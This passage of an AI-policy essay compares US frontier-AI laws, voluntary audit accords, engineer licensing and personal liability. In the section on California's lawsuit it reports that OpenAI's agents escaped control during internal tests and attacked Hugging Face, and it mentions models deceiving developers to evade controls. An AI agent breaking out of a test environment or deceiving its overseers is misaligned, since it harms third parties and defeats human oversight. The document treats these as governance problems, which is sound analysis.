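|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous year | Much the same companies |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same documents |
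| When they report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

In the safety framework, the company explains how it looks for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so the law covers models that have not been released to customers. Smaller companies that train models above the compute threshold must still publish basic information and report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

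These laws use revenue as the test, so they can miss a company that Ball and Ramakrishnan's version would cover. A start-up with rich investors and no product could spend $2 billion on research in a year and earn nothing, and most of SB 53 would not apply to it.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine frameworks, shows that legislators could not agree on whether to require outside audits. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's legislators dropped theirs from RAISE after fierce opposition. Both laws instead require companies to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois has since passed a similar law that does require audits.

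SB 53 is weak because it requires documents but sets no standard for their quality. Bullock notes that Elon Musk's xAI satisfies the law with a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. New York's financial regulator can write more detailed rules under RAISE, but Bullock doubts that it can supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal agency could. The fines are also small, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be liable for it.

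### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has tried several ways to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. According to CSIS, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether those rules obstruct its work. An executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws. Sacks blamed state legislatures for "bureaucratic hurdles", and CGTN (2026) quotes him calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America".

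States have resisted federal preemption of their AI laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) announced that Rob Bonta had joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing the inquiry. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. In December 2026, California's legislators were proposing to toughen SB 53.

Congress can override state laws, and the Great American AI Act would do so. The draft is a compromise between Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has long wanted to override state AI laws, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wants more oversight. Frontier developers would have federal duties much like those in SB 53. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, would become a regulator with $100 million a year and license auditors. The Commerce Department could set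 a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which SB 53 does not do.

In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock expects courts to read this phrase broadly. In an earlier case, federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California instead banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. By the same reasoning, a state law that a developer could obey only by changing how it trains its models might count as regulating development, even if the text mentioned only deployment.

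Bullock considers the federal part of the draft the best yet proposed, but thinks the draft as a whole would do more harm than good. It would remove state laws on other subjects, such as a Texas ban on developing AI that impersonates children in sexual conversations, and prevent states from responding to new dangers until the three years were over. He would accept a narrower trade in which federal audit and disclosure rules replaced only the equivalent state laws. That seems reasonable, since writing the same report for three states adds little safety, and a federal regulator could hire experts that no state can afford.

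### Inspectors inside the company

Disclosure laws depend on what a company chooses to write down, which an embedded evaluator can check. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have (quoted in Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. They could therefore see a problem months before a release and notice if engineers were ignoring a written rule.

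The White House chose a less intrusive form of inspection. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems.
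2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor makes an independent assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord set no dates, so the administration agreed on deadlines with the companies in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also promised minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same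 date.

The accord is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. For now, a company could meet its first deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if it ignored everything the auditor said. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it only "a start" and Sacks crediting the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for later legislation.

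### What makes an inspector independent?

Karpf objects that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by Anthropic has no such backing. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators on ordinary salaries would be tempted to apply and might avoid offending a future employer. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001.

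Auditors who depend on the company for work have a similar conflict of interest. Under the new Illinois law, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock predicts that auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

| Inspector | Who chooses the inspector? | Can the company refuse inspection? | Whose standard applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | The company | Yes, because its pledge is voluntary | Largely the company's own commitments |
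| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company | Yes, because the accord is voluntary | Standards the companies agree on |
| Auditors under the Illinois law | The company | No | General auditing standards and best practice |
| Auditors under the Great American AI Act | The company, from licensed auditors | No | Federal rules |
| Inspectors at US nuclear plants | The government | No | Federal rules |

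Who funds inspectors matters less than who controls the money. American nuclear companies fund most of their regulator's budget through compulsory fees, but they cannot fire inspectors or raise their pay for being lenient. AI developers could fund inspectors in the same way.

Congress also made private auditors more independent after Enron. Since 2002, listed companies have had to let a committee of independent directors hire their auditor, the auditor can no longer sell the company most kinds of consulting, and a public board inspects the audit firms. The lead auditor must change every five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior financial job with the client. Of these measures, the accord includes only the board committee.

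Karpf's comparison with Enron goes too far if it implies that invited evaluators are useless. METR's investigators published damaging findings about the Hugging Face attack, even though they worried about losing future invitations. A legal right of access would remove that worry, but independent experts would still be scarce, because most people who can judge a frontier model have worked for a developer or might want to. A regulator could pay more and require its staff to wait before joining the industry, though strict waiting periods would deter some good candidates.

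### California's suit against OpenAI

Companies are also the obvious defendants after an accident. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its staff cause through carelessness at work, so a victim does not have to find out which engineer made the mistake. The company can usually pay more than the engineer, and it decides how much to spend on preventing the next accident.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without necessary safeguards and making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80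 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

One of the state's two legal claims uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court may treat a company's false safety promise as deception, even if the promise was voluntary. This gives the White House Accord more legal weight than its text suggests, at least if a company lies about keeping it.

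The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a community shares. Its reach is uncertain. California's courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint knowing it was dangerous, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to a maker of opioid painkillers. Bonta will probably have to persuade a court that OpenAI's internal tests threatened the public and not just one company. Hugging Face says the intruders reached five customer datasets.

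The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both entities, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled as a separate violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents would probably affect the company more than the penalty.

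The case supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that the developer's conduct matters as much as the model. The complaint concerns isolation, monitoring and honesty, and some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The case also exposes a gap in SB 53, whose definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. An attack that injured nobody counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

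OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its complaint about unequal treatment is a fair criticism of using lawsuits to set industry standards, because a statute would bind its competitors too. Other states are also pressing the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states seeking answers about the attack, and Boone reports that at least eight had already sued over harm from its chatbot.

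### Do the largest companies write the rules?

The third claim for why regulation is futile is that it serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. This problem, called regulatory capture, can produce rules so expensive to follow that small competitors give up, or rules too weak to constrain large companies.

Compliance costs are a real danger to small companies when every company has the same duties. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but 0.05 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. A threshold based on revenue or spending largely prevents this problem by exempting small companies. SB 53 has such a threshold, so it does little to protect OpenAI or Anthropic from start-ups.

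There is better evidence that the industry has kept the rules weak. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were modest and matched what companies already did, while stricter ones failed. Requirements for emergency shutdown and outside audits were dropped during the process. A law that copies existing practice may stop companies from abandoning that practice, but it still lets them decide how much safety is enough.

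Sacks criticised Amodei's November plan for a federal law as regulatory capture. A large developer could afford the lawyers and staff needed for government testing, and an official who could block models might come to favour companies he knew well. These dangers are real, but parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. Anthropic uses AI to improve its models faster, and a waiting period would reduce that advantage. Sacks's preferred alternative is also open to capture. He praised the White House Accord, under which six of the largest companies set their own standards and hire their own auditors.

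Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He wants government to set the pace, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the agency could use its existing powers more aggressively. Anthropic's later conduct partly supports him, because the company is trying a much shorter wait between models than Amodei proposed for the law.

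Amodei can answer that this is why he wants a law. A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, while a legal limit would bind them all. In his November plan, he also moved towards Karpf's position by proposing that the government have the power to block releases and training runs. Karpf's warning still applies to how legislators use such a plan, because a company can support regulation in general while lobbying against the parts that would cost it most.

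Legislators can take a company's advice without accepting its draft. Anthropic published a draft transparency law in 2025 to influence the state debates. CSIS notes that Anthropic's draft was the only one of the nine frameworks without security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. SB 53 included such measures.

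## Should AI engineers need a licence?

A law that binds a company still leaves its managers to decide how the engineers work. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants the law to bind the engineers as well. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), she argued that people who build commercial AI should need a professional licence, and she worked out the details in a 2025 law review article.

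### Sharma's proposal

American states usually license professions, but Sharma wants Congress to create one federal board because AI products cross state lines. Engineers and members of the public would both sit on the board, and she suggests limiting practising engineers to at most half the seats.

The board would first have to define AI engineering. Training a model would count, but Sharma leaves open whether collecting the data or testing the model would. She wants the board, rather than the statute, to set the definition so that it can change as the work does. In medicine, for example, nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors once could. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not need a licence, because they are not selling a service to the public.

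Applicants would have to study at accredited universities and prove their competence. Sharma wants AI degrees to cover safety, security and ethics, which very few make compulsory. The board would decide whether to add an exam or a period of supervised work.

Licensed engineers would have to follow detailed practice standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years working on it, reviewing research, testing draft criteria and inviting public criticism.

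Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards to a professional tribunal, which could impose anything from a fine or extra training to the loss of the licence. People harmed by an AI system could also sue the engineer for malpractice, and a waiver in a contract would not protect the engineer. Sharma adds that the profession could hold whoever gives final approval responsible for the whole product, from the training data to the safety tests. The civil engineers' society took the same view of the seal after the Hyatt collapse.

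Sharma chooses engineers mainly because they act before anyone is hurt. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers built hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. She cites a review of 62 such models that found none of them fit for clinical use. The reviewers blamed basic errors in training and testing, which a licensing exam could plausibly have prevented. But the 62 models came from research papers, and her licence would not cover research. It would have applied only to people who turned such models into products for hospitals.

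Engineers also know more than regulators, who cannot match the industry's salaries. A statute can require developers to "red-team" a model (attack it to find its weaknesses), but it can't easily define a thorough attempt, because what counts as thorough changes as the methods improve. Sharma thinks a profession could keep its standards up to date and make engineers share safety information across companies. Engineers could also take their licences with them to a start-up, so she expects that licensing engineers would give large companies less protection from competition than licensing companies or models would.

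The claim about speed is doubtful. If AI engineers had started a manual like the psychiatrists' when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they would have finished it in 2026. Sharma expects the first standards to be cruder and forbid only the worst practices, which would take less time.

### An engineer told to skip a test

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Monday. An engineer, Ana, needs two more weeks to finish testing whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Her manager tells her to skip the rest of the testing and approve the release.

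Today Ana can obey, argue or resign. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but it does not let those staff stop a release. Under Sharma's scheme, Ana could refuse to sign because the profession's standards required the test. Her manager could not give the job to an unlicensed colleague. Any licensed engineer who signed, including Ana, could lose their licence, and victims could sue them if the model later helped a terrorist. The company would probably pay for its engineers' malpractice insurance, so it would also have a financial reason to wait.

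This is also Sharma's reply to the objection that managers make the important decisions in an AI company. A hospital's managers set the budget, but they can't make a doctor see so many patients that the care becomes negligent. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, quotes her as saying that a profession would let engineers dissent "without having to resign".

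Whether Ana could keep her job would depend on how specific the standard was. American employers can usually dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid. In 1975 Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, refused to work on human trials of a medicine because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued, citing the Hippocratic oath. New Jersey's supreme court ruled in 1980 that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee who refuses an order. Pierce still lost, because a general promise to do no harm did not clearly forbid the research. A rule that specified the test and when an engineer must complete it would give Ana a much stronger case.

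There is some evidence that engineers need such protection. BCS, the British professional body for IT, surveyed its members in August 2023 and received 1,304 replies. According to BCS's *Living with AI and emerging technologies*, 19 per cent had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year. Of those who described their employer's response, 41 per cent had received no support, and 13 per cent of that unsupported group said they had been threatened with dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left. That is about 13 people if only those who had faced a challenge answered these questions, so the survey shows that retaliation happens but not how common it is.

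### Oaths and registers

An oath is the easiest way to give engineers a duty to the public. In 2018 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published a version of the Hippocratic oath for people who work on AI. An oath may influence engineers who take it seriously, but nobody can bar them from the profession for breaking it, and Pierce's case shows that it may carry little weight in court.

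Sharma also talks of a Hippocratic oath, but she means a culture backed by a professional body. The American Medical Association, for instance, forbids doctors to assist in torture even where a government permits it. In 2023 Sharma presented a licensing law as the first step, but in October 2026 she told Gosier that creating such a culture would not be "a quick fix, like passing a law", and that engineers first need ways to meet and share what they know.

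Britain already has a voluntary register through BCS, the professional body for computing, which has about 70,000 members and can discipline those who break its code of conduct. But UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off* quotes its admission that "we can't stop people from practising". BCS wanted the government to turn chartered status, its higher professional grade, into a regularly renewed licence to practise in important areas of computing such as AI. It pointed to the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of people who ran local post offices.

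BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025), which focuses on the public sector, recommends that everyone in a technology job there, including contractors, should have to register. The register would matter most for high-impact work, such as building software that decides who can receive an essential service.

BCS supported the proposal with a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults on 6 and 7 August 2025. In it, 85 per cent wanted IT professionals whose systems affect the public to join a register and follow an independent code, like doctors or lawyers. 82 per cent wanted people in AI jobs with a high impact on people's lives to have to be chartered or registered. Three-quarters said registration would make them trust an IT professional more.

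The support is broad, but BCS published no results on what registration would cost or whether it would work. People may also readily agree with a comparison to doctors. BCS has an interest in the answer because it proposes that employers use its own register. Half of respondents said an independent professional body such as BCS should be responsible for standards, 46 per cent chose the government and 41 per cent a dedicated regulator. They could choose more than one, so they did not clearly prefer BCS to a public authority.

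### The first attempt to license software engineers

In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers as a separate kind of engineer. There was no exam for them yet, so the state's board accepted long experience and references instead.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading international society of computer scientists, came out against licensing in 1999. It called the idea premature and said licensing would not solve the problems of software quality. In 2000 it added that a system designed for civil engineers did not suit the way companies build software, and that a licence would give the public false assurance. It also argued that licensing would shut out many of the best engineers, partly because the exam that American engineers take early in their careers covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers study. The ACM also left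 a joint project to define what software engineers should know, because it feared the results would be used for licensing.

Supporters of licensing carried on, and in 2013 the state boards introduced a national exam in software engineering. Only 81 candidates took it in five sittings, and the boards held it for the last time in April 2019. Few people had reason to take it because of the industrial exemption. The episode shows that software engineers will not seek a licence they don't need, but it is weak evidence about a compulsory one.

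### Would the standards mean anything?

Critics apply the ACM's objection to AI too, saying that the field has no settled standards for a board to enforce. Choi (2024) tested this in *AI Malpractice* by going through the work of building a model. An engineer chooses the model's structure, its learning method and settings such as how much it changes after each batch of data. No theory predicts the best settings, and trying every combination would be impractical, so engineers start from what has worked before. Choi concludes that "folk wisdom" guides these decisions more than science does.

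However, Choi expects AI work to become easier to standardise than ordinary programming, because engineers choose from a fairly narrow range of options and can measure a model's errors. If a model recognises a representative sample of road signs, it will probably recognise similar signs, whereas a conventional program can fail at any step that nobody tested. This argument is more convincing for a model that reads road signs than for an AI agent. Choi acknowledges that checking a model's original output is harder, and that models often do worse in real use than in tests.

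His doubt about treating AI engineers as professionals has more to do with how courts judge professionals. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can find a whole industry careless. In 1928 two American tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but a court still held the owners of these two tugs liable. But in a malpractice case against a doctor, the jury usually decides only whether the doctor followed a practice that the profession accepts, even if only a minority of doctors favour it.

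The difference would matter if Ana skipped the test and someone then used the model to cause harm.

| Standard | What the court asks | If other developers skip the test too | If other developers run the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Did the defendant take reasonable care? | A jury could still find her careless | She would probably lose |
| Professional malpractice | Did the defendant follow accepted practice? | She would probably win | She would probably lose |
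| Strict liability | Did the activity cause the harm? | The defendant pays | The defendant pays |

Choi argues that the malpractice standard suits work that meets three conditions: it depends on judgement because the science is uncertain, it sometimes causes serious harm even when done well, and society cannot do without it. A lack of settled standards is therefore a reason to use the malpractice standard. If experts come to agree on how to build AI safely, he thinks courts can apply ordinary negligence.

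AI met the first two conditions when he wrote, but he did not think society depended on it yet. So for the time being he recommended strict liability, which American courts had applied to early aviation. By his reasoning, the case for treating AI as a profession gets stronger as more people and businesses rely on it.

Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether the malpractice standard depends on licensing. Sharma says courts will not apply it to AI engineers until the law licenses them. Choi replies that licences are neither necessary nor sufficient, because courts applied the standard to doctors and lawyers when their training was still rudimentary. Tobey found in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* that American courts had almost universally refused to hold software engineers to a professional standard. This fits Sharma's prediction but does not prove that the lack of a licence was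 the cause.

The malpractice standard could also protect careless companies. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Choi's article for the legal site Jotwell in 2024, gives the example of OpenAI. A jury applying ordinary negligence could find that the company had released ChatGPT too widely, given the dangers it knew about. Under the malpractice standard, OpenAI could avoid liability by arguing that it did more to prevent harm than most of its competitors.

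Sharma considers this deference a benefit because it protects diligent engineers from juries who blame them for bad luck. Her binding standards would reduce the risk that customary practice is careless, provided the profession made them strict. Legislators could also treat the engineer and the company differently. A tribunal could judge Ana by the profession's standards, while her employer paid for the damage whether or not anyone had been negligent.

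Sharma answers the complaint that AI is more art than science by saying that medicine is too, yet the medical profession can still forbid plainly bad treatment. She says that some people build models without understanding basic statistics, and that a profession could forbid this now. This is a good argument for a minimum standard in products such as medical software. It is weaker for frontier models, because their developers usually have enough statisticians.

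### Who is an AI engineer?

The security expert Bruce Schneier sees the appeal of Sharma's idea but writes that "it never seemed feasible" (Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*). One of his readers, a signal-processing engineer, asked whether he would need a licence to build a filter for a motor if someone had once called the same mathematics "AI". Another reader thought licensing suits fields that change slowly, because in faster-changing fields the exam tests skills that nobody uses any more.

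A frontier model raises the opposite difficulty, because hundreds of people may work on it. Some collect data, others keep the chips running, and others design the training or test the results. If all of them need a licence, the board must examine people in several occupations. If only the person who approves the release needs one, it is easy to define who must be licensed, but that person has to rely on what everyone else reports.

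Sharma's exemption for research leaves a more serious gap. She compares AI researchers in laboratories to medical scientists, who do not need a doctor's licence because they treat no patients. But medical experiments in a laboratory rarely harm strangers, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Under her exemption, the people who ran that test might not have needed a licence. To cover them, the board would have to license work on dangerous models even when the company did not plan to sell the models.

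The exemption for open-source contributors is easier to defend, since a board could not examine every volunteer in the world. But an unlicensed group could then remove the safeguards from a powerful model and publish the result. Sharma suggests that the profession could forbid its members to release the weights of highly capable models, so that a company such as Meta could not order its engineers to do so. Engineers in other countries could still release such weights.

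American developers also depend heavily on foreign staff. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022 only about 37 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States. A board that recognised only American degrees would shut out much of the field, or encourage companies to move the work abroad. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a licensed engineer's signature for any frontier model sold in the country, wherever the company had trained it.

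### Better work or higher prices?

Economists have found that licensing often raises prices without improving quality. In a 2015 review of research on many occupations, the Obama White House found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12. In 2020 Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that customers in an online market for home repairs cared about prices and reviews but hardly at all about whether a contractor had a licence. Where licensing rules were stricter, prices were higher and customers were no more satisfied.

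Licensing can save lives, though. In 2020, D. Mark Anderson and colleagues compared American states that had begun to license midwives at different times in the early twentieth century. They estimated that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent. Some midwives at the time had little training, and families had no good way to tell who was competent.

Sharma concedes that some licences are absurd. American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she says that critics lack the evidence to condemn licensing in general, and that even they accept it where customers can't judge the work. The evidence on prices is stronger than she allows. She is right about work that customers can't judge, and the point applies well to AI, because a customer reviewing a chatbot can't tell whether the same model would help a terrorist.

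None of these studies covers AI engineers. The price effect would probably be small for a frontier developer, because computing power makes up so much of its costs. It would be larger for a small business that had to hire a licensed engineer to adapt an existing model.

A professional board can also supervise its members poorly or protect them from competition. Sharma reports that American medical boards lack the staff to monitor doctors properly, while doctors have used their control of licensing to keep competitors out. She would give the AI board enough money, make its disciplinary decisions public and appoint outsiders to it. She also relies on competition law. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by dentists, that had stopped non-dentists from whitening teeth. That case concerned a state board, so Congress would probably need to write similar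 limits into the law creating a federal one.

A licence can fail to protect the public, as it did in accounting, one of the professions Sharma uses as a model. Enron's auditors at Arthur Andersen had professional licences, but their firm wanted to keep a valuable client. AI engineers often own shares in their employer, so they too can gain from a release that they have a professional duty to delay. Sharma notes that a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, enforces accounting standards, and she suggests giving the Federal Trade Commission the same role for AI.

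### What a licence certifies when AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a programming exam would test something that engineers do less and less. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, suggests learning from architects, who qualify without doing construction work. Junior architects begin with analysis and visualisations, and licensed colleagues review their work until the juniors can take responsibility for the detailed plans.

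Software engineers have traditionally learned by fixing small bugs before they design anything large. Companies that give the small jobs to AI have less reason to hire beginners. Bellack thinks that future engineers will need to learn to write clear specifications for AI agents and check what the agents produce, and that a licence could certify those skills. He adds that a beginner in charge of many agents can do far more damage than one who fixes bugs by hand. But architects usually take more than ten years from starting college to getting a licence, and an AI engineer's work may change several times in that period.

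Checking the work may also be too much for one person. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI agents write 100,000 lines of code a day and a careful engineer can review 400 lines an hour. Reviewing all of it would take 250 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 30 engineers. In practice, engineers would use AI for most of the checking too. Even a perfect review of the code would not show how a model behaves, because its behaviour depends mostly on what it learned in training.

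*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that licensing law has no way to describe what a signature means when the judgement behind the work was not the signer's. It suggests that a board could certify a particular way of working with AI instead of the whole practitioner, or that auditors could certify the workflow itself. It also suggests that the law could make licence holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Few engineers could afford that liability without their employer's insurance, and the employer usually designs the workflow, so these alternatives would in practice regulate the company as much as the engineer.

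A named engineer can still certify that the required tests of a frontier model took place, that she has read the results and that nobody overruled her objections. Legislators could require her signature on these points before each release or internal deployment, and give her a legal right to refuse and to inform the regulator. They would not have to define AI engineering or license thousands of people. But the company would still decide how much time, staff and computing power to give her for the tests, so it would need rules too.

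## What happens when individuals are held personally liable?

An engineer's signature protects the public only if she faces a penalty for signing falsely. A licensing board can end her career if she has a licence. Courts can impose damages or prison sentences on people in any profession. These penalties are easiest to justify against someone who clearly caused the harm, and in a large company there may be no such person.

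### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson has written about what he calls "the problem of many hands" since 1980. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) starts from two ordinary conditions for blaming someone. The person must have caused the outcome, which normally means it would not have happened without them, and they must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. When hundreds of people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone who meets both.

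In a hypothetical case, a frontier model helps a criminal make a poison. The data team left toxicology papers in the training data because removing them made the model worse at medicine. The training team rewarded the model for completing any task a user set. The safety team tested it only in English, and the criminal wrote in another language. The product team had just connected it to a tool that searches chemical suppliers. If any one team had acted differently, the plan would have failed, so all four meet the first condition. But no team knew what the others had done, and none could have foreseen the poisoning from its own work alone.

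Sometimes nobody meets even the first condition. If two managers can each approve a release alone and both do so, each can truthfully say that the model would have been released anyway. Thompson rejects this excuse because it would clear everyone. He counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had the other person not acted.

He thinks people give up on individual responsibility too early, and he rejects two other common excuses. An executive who pleads ignorance can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to hurry. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. Describing the failure more narrowly also makes it easier to identify who was responsible. For example, although no one at the AI company caused the poisoning single-handedly,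 someone there decided to test only in English.

Even so, Thompson concedes that individual blame has limits. Deciding to test in only one language is a modest mistake, and a few modest mistakes do not add up to responsibility for a mass poisoning.

### What one person can pay

Even when a court finds an individual liable, victims cannot recover more than that person owns. Someone with $2 million who contributes to $500 million of harm can cover 0.4 per cent of it. The victims lose the rest unless somebody else is also liable.

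The limit also weakens deterrence, an effect the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". Suppose two more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but would cost the company $1 million in sales and the engineer in charge a $50,000 bonus.

| Who is liable | Most they can lose | Average saving from the test | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
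|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer, who owns $2 million | $2 million | $20,000 | $50,000 | Release now |
| The company, which is worth $10 billion | $500 million | $5 million | $1 million | Run the test |

The test is worth $5 million to society, but an engineer who thought only about money would skip it. A real engineer would also fear bankruptcy, so she might instead refuse to work on anything risky, or insist that her employer insure her. If it does, the company pays anyway, so it makes more sense to hold the company liable from the start, as California is trying to do with OpenAI, and let it discipline careless staff.

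Companies, like individuals, can pay damages only up to what they are worth. A developer worth $10 billion could cover only 1 per cent of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so for harm on that scale, damages are a poor substitute for rules that apply beforehand.

Real cases show how wide the gap can be. In May 2026 a jury ordered Boeing to pay $49.5 million to the family of one of the 346 people who died in the 737 MAX crashes, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026). In Germany, Schebitz's *OLG Celle kippt VW-Haftungsvergleich mit Stadler* (2026) reports that Volkswagen agreed to accept €4.1 million from Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, which was 1.4 per cent of the roughly €300 million of damage attributed to him in the diesel scandal. A court in Celle ruled in October 2026 that the shareholders' approval of the deal was invalid. Nobody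 expected Stadler to pay €300 million, but the sum was negotiated, so it does not show how much he could have paid.

Yet Thompson also objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because then its members are all equally to blame or all excused. Shareholders bear a company's fine, while the manager responsible may have collected a bonus and left. Employers can often reimburse staff for legal costs and settlements, but only the individual can serve a prison sentence. When Volkswagen's chief executive and chairman settled a market-manipulation case in 2020 for €4.5 million each, the company reportedly paid for both.

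Prison is a cruel penalty for an honest misjudgement, but a suitable one for lying and concealment. Someone who knowingly gives a regulator a false test result understands on her own what she is doing, and she can avoid the crime by telling the truth. Limiting prison to such cases therefore leaves honest staff with little to fear and mostly avoids the problem of many hands, where blame is hard to assign because many people contributed to the outcome.

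### Volkswagen's engineers and managers

The Volkswagen diesel fraud is the best test of this reasoning, because courts in two countries have punished people at several levels of the company. Its engineers could not design a diesel engine that met American emissions limits, so they wrote software that cheated the official tests.

| Person | Job | Main reason for punishment | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
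| James Liang | Engineer | Made the software work and helped to hide it | 40 months in prison |
| Oliver Schmidt | Manager of the US environment office | Deceived American regulators | 84 months in prison and a $400,000 penalty |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel development | Could have stopped the fraud | 4½ years in prison |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | Helped take the decision to cheat | 2 years 7 months in prison |
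| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Member of the brand's development board | Learned of the fraud in 2013 and let it continue | 1 year 3 months, suspended |
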